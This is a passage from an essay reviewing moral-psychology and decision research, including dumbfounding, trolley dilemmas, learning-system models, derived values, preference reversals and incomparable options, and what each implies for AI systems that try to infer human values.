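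Haidt also cites a 1993 study of Americans and Brazilians, which asked about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants' answers about whether seeing the act would bother them predicted their moral judgements better than their answers about whether it harmed anyone. But this is a correlation, and Haidt criticises other psychologists for inferring causes from correlations. They had found that people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and concluded that the belief explains the opposition. Haidt replies that the opposition could equally have produced the belief. By the same argument, people might be bothered by the flag-cleaning because they have already judged it wrong.

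Sotala treats Haidt's intuitions as another way that concepts acquire feeling, and suggests that an AI system could predict how a person would settle a conflict between two intuitions. Haidt describes people thinking about each side in turn until one feels right. Sotala points out that the outcome could then depend on the order in which a person meets their dilemmas, since an intuition that loses once may be weaker the next time. In that case there may be no single set of final values for a system to predict. Sotala considers letting the system nudge people towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, provided that their present values approve of this. That condition is important because a person has no reason to hold a value just because it is easy to satisfy.

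### Whether people believed the story

The story of Julie and Mark shows people judging without reasons only if those people accept that nobody was harmed. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it easy to believe that the siblings would keep their secret (83), but hard to believe that the sex would not damage the relationship (25) or that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings and those close to them (20).

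Next, Royzman and colleagues tried to produce dumbfounding on purpose. Of 28 students, 21 condemned the act. An interviewer told nearly all of the 21 that it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which looks like Haidt's result. But all 21 also said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

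In a third study, 53 students answered questions several weeks apart. Only 14 both believed that the siblings had done no harm and held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of those 14 approved of what the siblings did. Of the other four, one changed her judgement when interviewed, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The last student, about 2 per cent of the 53, was dumbfounded in Haidt's sense.

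The 2 per cent is less informative than it sounds, because 39 of the 53 students could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they said, and the other 14 are too few to give a rate. A more useful result is that most students who had no reason to condemn the act didn't condemn it. The students' reported disgust also added no significant information about their judgements once Royzman and colleagues controlled for whether the students thought the relationship would suffer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that disgust alone was responsible for the judgements.

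Haidt's claim that the judgement comes before the reasons holds up better. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people quickly infer harm when they see a wrong, so some of the students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they had already condemned them. Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund reported another experiment in 2008, quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, in which half the participants had to do an attention task while being interviewed. Those participants were dumbfounded more often, but their judgements were no different and they were no easier to persuade. So finding reasons takes mental effort, and the judgement seems to need less of it. The result doesn't show that the judgement was a feeling, because a person can also recall a belief such as "incest ruins families" with hardly any effort.

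An AI system that learned values by interviewing people could make the same mistake as Haidt's interviewer. If it rebutted every reason someone gave, it might conclude that their value was only a feeling, when they still held a belief about harm and had just stopped mentioning it. It would then fail to predict that better evidence about harm could change their mind.

### The switch and the footbridge

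Haidt's model does little to explain why people reason to an unwelcome conclusion in some cases and follow their feelings in others. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene proposed a dual-process theory to explain this, and tested it with two dilemmas already famous in philosophy. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge beside a large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it. Either action kills one person and saves five, but people approve of diverting the trolley much more often than of pushing the man.

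According to Greene, everyone can compare the number of deaths, and controlled reasoning favours saving the five in both cases. But the thought of pushing a man to his death also sets off an automatic emotional response, which the thought of pulling a lever sets off less strongly or not at all. Greene therefore links deontological judgements, which respect a rule whatever the consequences, to emotion, and cost-benefit judgements to reasoning. He first supported this with brain scans.

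The difference between the two cases is one of the more reliable findings in moral psychology. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. They included a third dilemma, the loop, in which you divert the trolley onto a track where one worker's body will stop it. Averaged over the countries, 81 per cent of participants would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young men with a college education, so the percentages are poor estimates of what whole populations think. Self-selection less easily explains why the order was the same in every country.

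In the footbridge case, unlike the switch case, you use your own bodily force on the man, and his death is a means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Greene and colleagues separated these two factors in 2009. In a 2022 study, a consortium of 140 laboratories repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Participants rated how acceptable each act was from 1 to 9. Having to use bodily force lowered the ratings by 0.59 points in the Western cluster, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern. Using the death as a means lowered them by 1.46, 0.99 and 1.47 points, respectively.

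These figures exclude more than four-fifths of the participants, mainly people who already knew such dilemmas or failed attention checks. The test of bodily force, for example, used data from 1,569 people. But both effects also appeared in all three clusters when the researchers included everyone. Greene's further finding that force matters more when the death is a means was clearly replicated only in the Western cluster.

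Answers to these dilemmas may also reflect more than the person's evaluation of the act. Awad and colleagues found that people approved of sacrifice less in countries where it is hard to make new friends and therefore hard to replace old ones (the correlation was 0.67 for the switch case). They suggest an explanation based on earlier studies, in which people who approved of sacrificing one to save five seemed less trustworthy to others. If that is right, some participants were protecting their reputations, perhaps without knowing it, and a system that treated their answers as a direct report of their values would get those values wrong.

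### Why "emotion against reason" is the wrong contrast

This evidence confirms that people respond to force and to means, but it doesn't confirm that emotion explains the response. Some evidence also conflicts with the idea that reasoning favours the cost-benefit answer. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments (with 165, 249 and 503 participants) in which some participants had to think about their reasons and others had to rely on intuition. Those who thought about their reasons were more sensitive to moral norms. They were more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it.

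More fundamentally, calculating consequences does not by itself give anyone a reason to choose one act over another, a point Haidt takes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. You can work out that an act will kill many innocent people, but this gives you no reason to hold back unless you care about those people. So anyone who diverts the trolley to save five lives must already value lives. Greene's two processes therefore both need values, and they must differ in what the values attach to and how the mind uses them.

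In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately replaced Greene's contrast with one from research on learning. Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) distinguishes three systems, which evidence suggests use at least partly separate brain circuits. Model-based evaluation works out consequences and attaches values to *outcomes*. Model-free evaluation relies on past experience and attaches a value to the *action* itself. The Pavlovian system produces automatic tendencies to approach what predicts something good and to hold back from what predicts harm.

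All three could affect what Ruth does about Daniel's novel. Using model-based evaluation, she predicts that the truth will upset him tonight but may save him thirty refusals. Model-free evaluation uses the value of −0.36 that she learned from two bad evenings with other friends, even if Daniel takes criticism better than they did. A Pavlovian response makes her hesitate to say anything as she pictures his face falling.

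A moral rule can be a model-free value. If Ruth's parents punished her for lying, lying may now have a negative value for her even when a particular lie would do no harm. She would follow a rule against lying without reasoning from it or even having it in mind. A stored value could also explain why people condemn the incest in the sibling story, though neither Haidt nor Royzman and colleagues propose this. Contraception and secrecy change the consequences of incest but would not change a stored value for the act, so people could still condemn it after every argument about consequences had failed.

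But few people have committed incest or pushed anyone off a bridge, so it is unclear how they could have learned a value for either. Crockett offers several answers. Children learn that hitting and pushing bring punishment and cries of distress, and adults warn them about what happens to those who hurt others. People also learn by watching what happens to others. And the model-based system can train the model-free one by simulating an action and its results, so people can acquire a value for something they have only thought about.

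Because of this last possibility, a model-free aversion can change when a person thinks through new facts. The Pavlovian tendency to hold back is more like a reflex. A person can learn that new things predict harm, but the reaction to that prediction is fixed. This difference would help an AI system identify which of a person's aversions might change with reflection.

The theory applies most naturally to people choosing their own actions. Participants who read Haidt's story judge what two strangers did and have nothing to choose themselves. Similarly, a learned aversion to lying does not explain why Ruth thinks Daniel ought to be honest too. Perhaps people judge others by imagining themselves doing the same thing, but that is a further assumption.

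### Adding the votes

Crockett describes each system as voting for the action it favours. In the mathematical models from which the idea comes, the votes are numbers. The model adds the values that the systems give to an action and turns the total into a probability of choosing it. When the alternative is to do nothing, and doing nothing scores zero, the rule is

P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−T))

Here T is the total for the action and e is about 2.718. A total of zero gives a probability of one half, and larger totals bring the probability closer to one.

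Crockett compares the footbridge case with a trapdoor case, in which you pull a lever that drops the man from the bridge onto the track. The outcome is the same as when you push him, but people object less to pulling the lever. The scores below are invented for illustration and measure each action relative to doing nothing.

| Action | Model-based | Model-free | Pavlovian | Total | Probability of acting |
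|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | +4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| Open the trapdoor | +4 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 88% |

The model-based score is the same in both rows because the consequences are the same. Pushing people has led to worse outcomes in the past than pulling levers, so its model-free score is lower. Pushing also brings to mind the man's terrified face and screams, which strengthen the Pavlovian tendency to hold back. Neither difference is large, but together they make pushing the man unlikely, even though pulling the lever is likely.

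Many other scores would produce the same percentages. If pushing scored −5 on the model-free measure and 0 on the Pavlovian one, the total would still be −1. Counting choices therefore cannot show how much each system contributes, so experimenters have to change one system while leaving the others alone. Crockett cites effects of brain injury and of serotonin as evidence of this kind. Averages over many people are even less informative. The 51 per cent who would push in the study by Awad and colleagues might mean that everyone is torn, or that about half the participants would always push and the rest never would.

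Adding the scores also means that saving enough lives can outweigh the objection to pushing. If many more lives were at stake and the model-based score for pushing rose from +4 to +8, the total would become +3 and the probability of pushing would rise to 95 per cent. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is wrong however many lives it saves would not choose this way. An enormous negative score can reproduce that person's choices in the model, but it represents an absolute prohibition as a very strong objection that could still be outweighed.

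### Which votes an AI system should count

An AI system that observed only a person's choices would learn the total scores, but it might need the separate scores to decide what the person values. Suppose someone refuses to push the man but says, after thinking about it, that it shouldn't matter whether you use your hands or a lever. By that person's own standard, part of the refusal was a reflex, and a helpful AI system would give that part less weight. Another person might say that being unable to push a man to his death is part of being decent. Both people could have identical scores, so the scores alone would not determine what the AI system should do for either of them.

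The other systems' votes should count alongside the model-based one. Working out consequences is reliable when there are few of them, but it quickly becomes unmanageable as they multiply, and Crockett suggests that rules keep people out of trouble when outcomes are uncertain. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) illustrates this with the play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots down a hijacked airliner carrying 164 people because it is heading for a stadium holding 70,000. About 36 per cent of those who saw the play found him guilty. Comparing the number of lives at stake seems to favour the pilot, but the passengers might have overpowered the hijackers, and his act might have weakened the general rule against killing.

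Trolley dilemmas hide this advantage of rules because they stipulate that the outcomes are certain. Maier and colleagues point out that these dilemmas also tend to make the cost-benefit answer an action and the rule-following answer an omission, so a person who dislikes intervening will look like someone who follows rules. They prefer more realistic dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend the truth about their bad cooking, which is almost the same as Ruth's. Their experiments suggest that people learn from outcomes whether to rely on cost-benefit reasoning or on rules.

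*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) goes further and treats whole ethical theories as strategies for minds with limited resources. A person can consider more of those affected by a decision, or follow the consequences for fewer of them further into the future, but cannot do both without limit. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that an AI system that copied human judgements would also copy human limitations, and that it should instead develop moral reasoning that expands with its capacity. However, their mathematics measures a strategy by how close it comes to a fixed moral objective, which somebody has to supply. A more capable system can drop people's refusal to push someone to their death if that refusal is a shortcut towards good outcomes, but if people value not pushing in itself, a system that dropped the refusal would be pursuing a different objective from theirs.

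### Harm as a means

The votes explain why pushing seems worse than opening a trapdoor, but not why opening a trapdoor seems worse than diverting the trolley onto a side track, since each requires only a lever. To explain this, Crockett proposes that the Pavlovian system also interferes with the calculation of consequences. People work through what might happen step by step, and they tend to stop when a step leads to something horrible. Researchers call this pruning because it cuts off a branch of the tree of possible consequences. It can happen even when something good lies further along the branch.

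Suppose the five lives are worth +5 and the one death −1. Without pruning, both actions are worth 5 − 1 = 4. Now suppose pruning reduces everything on a branch, from the death onwards, to a fifth of its value.

In the switch case, the death and the rescue are on separate branches. The trolley leaves the main track, which saves the five, and enters the side track, which kills the one. Pruning affects only the second branch, so the action is worth 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. In the trapdoor case, there is one branch. The man falls and dies, his body stops the trolley, and then the five are safe. Pruning at his death also removes most of the value of the rescue, which leaves 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8. The two actions have the same consequences, but the mind counts the full benefit only in the switch case.

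Pruning might also explain why, at least in Western countries, bodily force matters more when the death is a means to an end. If pushing is more horrible than pulling a lever, we would expect people to prune its branch more severely. Reducing that branch to a tenth of its value would lower the value of killing as a means from 0.8 to 0.4, but would hardly change the value of an action whose victim is on a separate branch.

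However, this explanation implies that people should be almost as willing to kill four people as to kill one in order to save five. That seems unlikely, and it would be easy to test. The implication follows because pruning made the switch case look better than the full calculation did by reducing the weight of the man on the side track. With four people there, the full calculation gives 5 − 4 = 1, while the pruned one gives 5 − 0.8 = 4.2. Crockett could reply that people prune less when a dilemma states the number of deaths, but every trolley dilemma does that.

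### Parsing the story first

Pruning depends on where the death lies in the decision tree, so people have to build the tree first. Participants in these experiments read a few sentences about a man, a lever and a trolley. The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that the most important part of moral judgement is turning such a description into acts, causes and intentions. He calls the system that does this a universal moral grammar, by analogy with the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that people have unconscious knowledge of the rules of language.

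In Mikhail's account, people first work out the order of events and what causes what. They then infer the agent's goal, which events are means to it and which are side effects. They apply rules only after that. One rule prohibits killing. Another, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, sometimes permits a harm that is a side effect of achieving something good, but not a harm used as a means. The trapdoor case breaks this second rule because the harm is a means, while the side track case does not because the harm is a side effect.

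Mikhail's theory explains dumbfounding differently. People who say they just know an act is wrong might have applied a rule that they cannot put into words. Similarly, most English speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and this does not mean that their judgement is only a feeling. Haidt's definition of an intuition is compatible with this explanation, because it requires only that the person be unaware of the steps behind the judgement.

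Crockett accepts that people need some such parsing and assigns it to the model-based system. She objects that Mikhail's theory doesn't explain how the brain attaches values to acts and outcomes, or how it combines those values into a judgement. The doctrine of double effect also leaves out bodily force. Pushing the man and dropping him through a trapdoor both use his death as a means, but force lowered people's ratings in all three groups of countries. Mikhail would need another rule to explain that, perhaps one against laying hands on people, while Crockett can explain it by what people have learned about pushing.

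The worldwide agreement does not favour either theory. Awad and colleagues reasonably infer that basic mental processes, rather than local norms, explain why the three dilemmas come in the same order everywhere. An inborn moral grammar would produce the same order everywhere, but so would ordinary learning if children in every country find that pushing people gets them into trouble.

The two theories differ most in how they explain the distinction between means and side effects. Mikhail treats it as part of what people know about right and wrong, while Crockett treats it as a by-product of recoiling from unpleasant thoughts. The theories could be compared using harms too mild to make anyone recoil, such as the loss of a few coins. On Crockett's account, pruning should then disappear, and so should the distinction. On Mikhail's, the distinction could remain, because a rule about intentions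 could still apply.

The answer would change what an AI system should learn. Suppose Daniel plans to spend his savings on publishing the novel himself. Ruth could tell him honestly that it isn't ready, knowing that this will hurt him, or she could make him so ashamed of the book that he gives up. Suppose also that he would be equally hurt and would keep his savings either way. Many people would think the second choice worse, because Ruth uses his pain to get what she wants. A system that recorded only outcomes would treat the two choices the same. It would miss one of Ruth's moral values if Mikhail is right, but perhaps only a quirk in how she thinks about unpleasant things if Crockett is right. Even then, Ruth might want the system to respect the difference.

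## Values as chains of reasons, or as judgements made up on the spot

Crockett treats working out consequences as one of three systems that rate an action, whereas De Font-Reaulx argues that people derive most of their values this way. For example, Miriam values her flu vaccine because she does not want flu and believes the vaccine will help. If you ask why she minds having flu, she may say that it hurts. If you ask why she minds pain, she probably won't have a further reason. David Hume described a similar exchange with a man who exercises for his health, and used the term "ultimate end" for something a person values without being able to give a further reason.

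Many psychologists who study choice doubt that such questions always uncover something already there. They think people often have no preference until someone asks for one, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind.

### Values that nobody has acted on

People care about far more outcomes than they ever act on. De Font-Reaulx calls the difficulty this creates for AI the value generalization problem. For example, de Font-Reaulx would not want a scorpion in the bedroom but has never found one there, so this value does not appear in any record of past behaviour. Two AI systems' models of a person could match on everything the person has ever done and still differ on scorpions, new technologies and unprecedented catastrophes. A system that only picks the next song can ignore most of these outcomes, but a more powerful system can cause more of them.

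Statistics can fill some of the gaps. Spotify, for example, uses what similar listeners play to predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. Such prediction works less well when a decision depends on someone's personal circumstances, and it fails when nothing like the outcome has happened before.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that AI systems infer people's values as other people do, by working out how those values follow from more basic values and beliefs. You can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom you have never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because you assume that the cousin values health and believes scorpions sting. You can also reason in the other direction, and infer from Miriam getting a flu injection that she wants to avoid flu. A utility function supports neither inference, since it doesn't record that a person holds one value because of another.

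The scorpion example is less conclusive than it seems, because you might assume that other people resemble you without working through any chain of reasons. It would be more informative to assure the cousin that this scorpion could not sting. If the cousin still wanted it out of the room, concern for health would not be the whole explanation.

### Calculating a derived value

De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value of an outcome o:

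V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value that o has in itself, and the sum runs over every other outcome x that o affects. Impact is the difference that o makes:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

P(x | o) is how likely the person thinks x is if o happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, not having it is worth 0, and the injection itself is worth −1. She thinks her risk of flu is 0.4 without the vaccine and 0.1 with it. Her expected value from flu is therefore 0.1 × (−10) = −1 with the vaccine and 0.4 × (−10) = −4 without it. The impact is −1 − (−4) = +3, so the total value of being vaccinated is −1 + 3 = +2.

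For someone who is already immune, the vaccine makes no difference to the risk, so the impact is 0 and the total is −1, all of it from the unpleasantness of the needle. The same is true of the useless second injection that a system might offer Miriam.

The probabilities have to reflect what causes what. People who carry tissues are more likely to have flu, but throwing the tissues away wouldn't cure it. De Font-Reaulx therefore has the person imagine intervening to bring about o while leaving its usual causes unchanged.

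Impact also differs from the values that the temporal-difference rule learns, which are estimates of how well things will go from a given situation. The rule would give Miriam −2 for being vaccinated (−1 for the needle and −1 for the remaining risk) and −4 for being unvaccinated. Both numbers are negative, and only the difference between them shows the reason to have the injection. The impact formula calculates that difference directly.

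### Where the chains run out

The formula explains how values derive from basic ones, but it does not explain the basic ones. The simplest proposal is that r measures pleasure and pain, which de Font-Reaulx rejects as empirically implausible. People also value freedom of speech, Liverpool scoring and the survival of the tiger. Miriam's health does not benefit from a tiger in a forest she will never visit. If many such things have basic value, a system has to learn each one separately and faces the generalization problem again each time. Sotala's concepts that carry feeling could supply the missing values of r, so the two theories may describe different parts of the same process.

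False beliefs cause a different problem. Suppose Miriam has read that the vaccine gives people flu, and thinks it would raise her risk from 0.4 to 0.5. The impact is now −5 − (−4) = −1 and the total is −2, so she refuses, although she dislikes flu as much as before. A system that assumed she knew the medical facts might conclude that she doesn't mind being ill. To avoid this, it would have to estimate her beliefs and values together, but many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Knowing beforehand that Ben hates anchovies would suggest that he misread the label, but a system does not always know such things.

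Some moral rules do not behave like means to an end. Ruth might value honesty because it protects trust. But suppose she told Daniel a lie that he could never discover and that harmed nobody. The impact on trust would be zero, yet many people would still think the lie wrong. We can account for this judgement by giving every lie a basic value of, say, −5. Now suppose Ruth could stop five other people from telling similar lies by telling one herself. The formula gives −5 + 25 = +20, so she should lie. Someone who sees honesty as a rule for their own conduct may refuse. The formula can represent this person if they value "I do not lie" rather than "there are fewer lies". But then honesty is a basic value, and the theory no longer explains why they hold it.

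### Asking for a choice and asking for a price

The formula also assumes that Miriam has a definite r for the needle before anyone asks. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic questions this assumption by quoting a story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, and another calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks many preferences are like the third umpire's pitches. The main evidence is that people contradict themselves when asked for the same preference in two ways.

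In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) set out to produce such contradictions. They paired safe bets with long shots of about the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, which is worth $3.95 on average. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, which is worth $3.94. In each pair, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept to sell each one.

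Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students, or 73 per cent, set a higher price on the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions, but 83 per cent of the students never chose the long shot while pricing the safe bet higher. The students also reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

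Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people set prices. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They don't adjust far enough, so they price a bet with a $16 prize too high. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds and the possible losses matter more. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. Differences in the amount to win affected only the prices people bid, and differences in the amount to lose affected only which bet they chose.

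The students in these two experiments knew that the gambles were imaginary, but real money did not remove the effect. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* describes how Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study at a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played for chips worth 25 cents each. Slovic reports that, for one typical pair of bets, 87 per cent of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then designed an experiment to discredit the finding. They controlled for thirteen possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, and still found reversals.

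These experiments show that people do not derive their prices and choices from a single stored number, but do not rule out stored values altogether. Nearly all participants presumably wanted more money and better odds. They may have had no fixed rate for trading one against the other, and instead settled on a rate based on how the question was worded.

### Value as a rank in memory

More radically, *Decision by sampling* (Stewart, Chater and Brown, 2006) proposes that people have no inner scale even for money. In this account, a person judges an amount by comparing it with a small sample of other amounts, some on offer and some remembered. Its value is its rank in that sample, measured as the fraction of the other amounts it exceeds. Suppose someone considering $12 also sees $5 and $20 and remembers recent payments of $8 and $35. The $12 exceeds two of the four, so its value is 0.5. With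 different amounts on offer or in memory, its value could be 0.25 or 1.

If people judge an amount of money by comparing it with other amounts they have seen recently, the prices they have just paid should affect which gambles they choose. Ungemach, Stewart and Reimers (2011), in *How Incidental Values From the Environment Affect Decisions About Money*, stopped 180 customers leaving a university supermarket and offered each a lottery in exchange for their receipt. The customers could choose a 55 per cent chance of winning £0.50 or a 15 per cent chance of winning £1.50. For someone who had just paid £0.35, £0.79, £0.99 and £1.19, £0.50 ranks above only one of the prices and £1.50 ranks above all four, so the larger prize should seem much better and the riskier lottery more attractive. Someone who had bought only a £3 item should find the prizes more alike, because both rank below £3. The estimated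 probability of choosing the riskier lottery rose from 43 per cent when none of the prices on the receipt lay between the prizes to 73 per cent when all of them did.

People who buy different things may also differ in how they gamble, so Ungemach and colleagues randomly assigned 200 university staff to judge products priced either between the two lottery prizes or outside that range. Of those who saw prices between the prizes, 47 per cent chose the riskier lottery, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

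Later evidence counts against the explanation by rank. Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin, in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, point out that the two groups of staff also saw different ranges of prices, £0.74 to £1.07 in one group and £0.19 to £3.80 in the other. This difference could have caused the effect. In their experiment, 728 people made 60 practice choices with either mostly low or mostly high sums, but almost the same range. Everyone then faced the same six choices. Decision by sampling predicts that people who had practised with low sums would take more risks. The low-sum group took the risky option 45 per cent of the time and the high-sum group 44 per cent, and the analysis favoured no effect by about 12 to 1. Forsgren and colleagues acknowledge that the sums in the test choices might have displaced the earlier ones from memory after a single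 choice, but an effect that disappears so easily would seldom matter outside a laboratory.

Even so, describing the choices differently had a large effect. Forsgren and colleagues presented the same sums and probabilities either as gambles or as online jobs that might or might not pay. People with little experience of such jobs chose the risky option less than 30 per cent of the time when the options were gambles, and about 60 per cent of the time when they were jobs. They may have made up their preferences on the spot, but de Font-Reaulx's formula offers another explanation. People may have thought that working carefully would improve their chances of being paid. In that case, they valued money the same way in both versions, and only their estimate of P differed.

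### What stays the same

Most of the evidence that people construct preferences on the spot comes from options that are nearly equal in value. If the long shot in the first pair offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16,000, hardly anybody would choose the safe bet or price it above the long shot. The cousin's view of scorpions is probably just as predictable. A person can have stable preferences between options that differ greatly in value and still make up a preference on the spot when the options are close.

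Other results suggest that preferences improvised during a decision don't last. People's preferences shift while they make a decision, but Simon and colleagues (2008) found that they returned to baseline within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But preferences can only return to a baseline if something about them persists. Similarly, *Does choice change preferences*, a large preregistered experiment with lotteries for real money, found no support for the idea that merely choosing an option makes people prefer it.

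Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated even the reversals between prices and choices in 1990 and 1994, using experimental markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered what they had preferred all along, or they may just have learned a rule that stopped them losing money. If an AI system questioned someone until their answers agreed, we would likewise not know whether those answers showed what the person had valued all along.

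### Options that people cannot rank

Careful thought does not always produce a ranking. You might compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist and find neither better. Philosophers test whether you think the two are equal by slightly improving one of them. If the careers were equal, adding two days' holiday to the lawyer's career should make it better than the artist's. If you still can't say which is better, although you would clearly rather be a lawyer with the extra holiday than without it, you did not think the original careers were equal.

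Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, gave this test to people recruited online. Of the 42 who found neither the lawyer's nor the artist's career better, 33 (79 per cent) still found neither better after the lawyer gained two extra days' holiday. Other participants compared jobs at two similar law firms. Of the 92 who found neither job better, only 9 (10 per cent) still did after one firm offered the extra days. So people distinguish options they cannot rank from options that are equal.

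Only 20 of the 99 people who saw the lawyer and the artist showed the full pattern, which is fewer than these percentages suggest. Those 20 were the people among the 33 who also said that a lawyer's career with two extra days of holiday was better than the same career without them. The other 13 may have thought two days too trivial to matter.

In a separate study, Messerli and Reuter asked people how many extra days of holiday would settle a choice between being a lawyer and being an architect. The average was about nine. If the two careers were strictly incomparable, the extra holiday could sway people only through its own appeal, so people who value holidays more should have needed fewer days. They didn't, so Messerli and Reuter infer that the careers were roughly comparable. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 71 participants and the choice was imaginary, but it fits a simple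 model. Suppose someone can say only that being a lawyer is worth between nine days of holiday less and nine days more than being an architect. Adding two days of holiday to the lawyer's job moves the range to between −7 and +11, which still includes zero, so the choice remains unsettled. Adding ten days moves it to between +1 and +19, so the person prefers being a lawyer.

This range could also represent a person who has an exact preference but knows it only roughly. Messerli and Reuter think this implausible, because most people still could not decide after the improvement. But the improvement was only two days' holiday, which is tiny compared with a career, so people who knew their preferences only roughly would give the same answers. An AI system could find an exact preference by asking more questions if one exists, but otherwise the questions might create the preference that the system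 then reported.

People may give vague answers about imaginary careers because their answers don't affect what they receive. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) used real money instead. They told participants that an algorithm would use their answers to predict which gamble they would prefer in a question they never saw, and that their payment would depend on this prediction. Participants could say that they did not know how they ranked two gambles, and the algorithm ignored those comparisons. In the main sample, 39 per cent gave this answer at least once, but for only 2 to 3 per cent of comparisons.

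Those figures may be too low. When Nielsen and Rigotti presented the same gambles but required a choice, 94 per cent of participants contradicted at least one clear preference they had stated in the other version. The contradictions were most frequent in the comparisons that other people had said they could not rank. Counting them as unreported missing preferences would raise the share of unranked comparisons to 16 per cent. Better information would not supply most of the missing preferences, because 36 per cent of the people who were sure of the odds still said they could not rank some gambles. This is a problem for the chain model, which can explain a missing preference by an uncertain belief but not by an imprecise basic value.

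### One scale or several

De Font-Reaulx's formula adds up the impacts of an outcome, so every value must be on one scale. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people have no such scale. They think people compare options only with respect to a particular "covering value", such as how good a job candidate is at research, or at teaching. If both matter, people in their view can't weigh better research against better teaching, so they can only pick one covering value or count how many covering values each candidate wins on.

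Counting wins can lead in a circle. Walasek and Brown illustrate this with three apartments, ranked from 1 (best) to 3:

| | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Apartment 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Someone comparing two apartments might choose the one that is better on at least two of location, size and rent. If apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size, they will choose 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. No utility function can represent these choices, because apartment 1 would need a higher utility than itself. An AI system that used the same rule, comparing two apartments and then the winner with the third, would recommend whichever apartment it considered last.

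Walasek and Brown discuss an objection involving a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection. Treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001, and she would accept it without hesitation, which suggests that she can weigh the two dangers against each other. Walasek and Brown reply that she might be following a simpler rule, without weighing anything. But she would presumably hesitate if the treatment raised the risk by 0.9, and a rule based only on the infection could not explain why. People seem able to roughly compare different values, at least when the difference is large. A system could represent this with a range of exchange rates, and consult the person when the answer depends on which rate it uses.

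A person who cannot rank two careers can still rationally choose one. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that the small-improvement test need not reveal a problem for rational choice. Someone who becomes an artist when neither career was better has made no mistake, and an AI system should not infer from the choice that this person thought art was the better career.

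### Many small values

If people's values vary with the situation, the situation may be part of the value, as Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in their shard theory in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner worked, describes values as influences on decisions, called shards, that reinforcement has built up and that are active only in certain contexts. For example, if a friend smiles at your joke and you find this rewarding, your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell the joke. After many such occasions, you have a friendship shard, which pushes you towards similar actions in similar circumstances.

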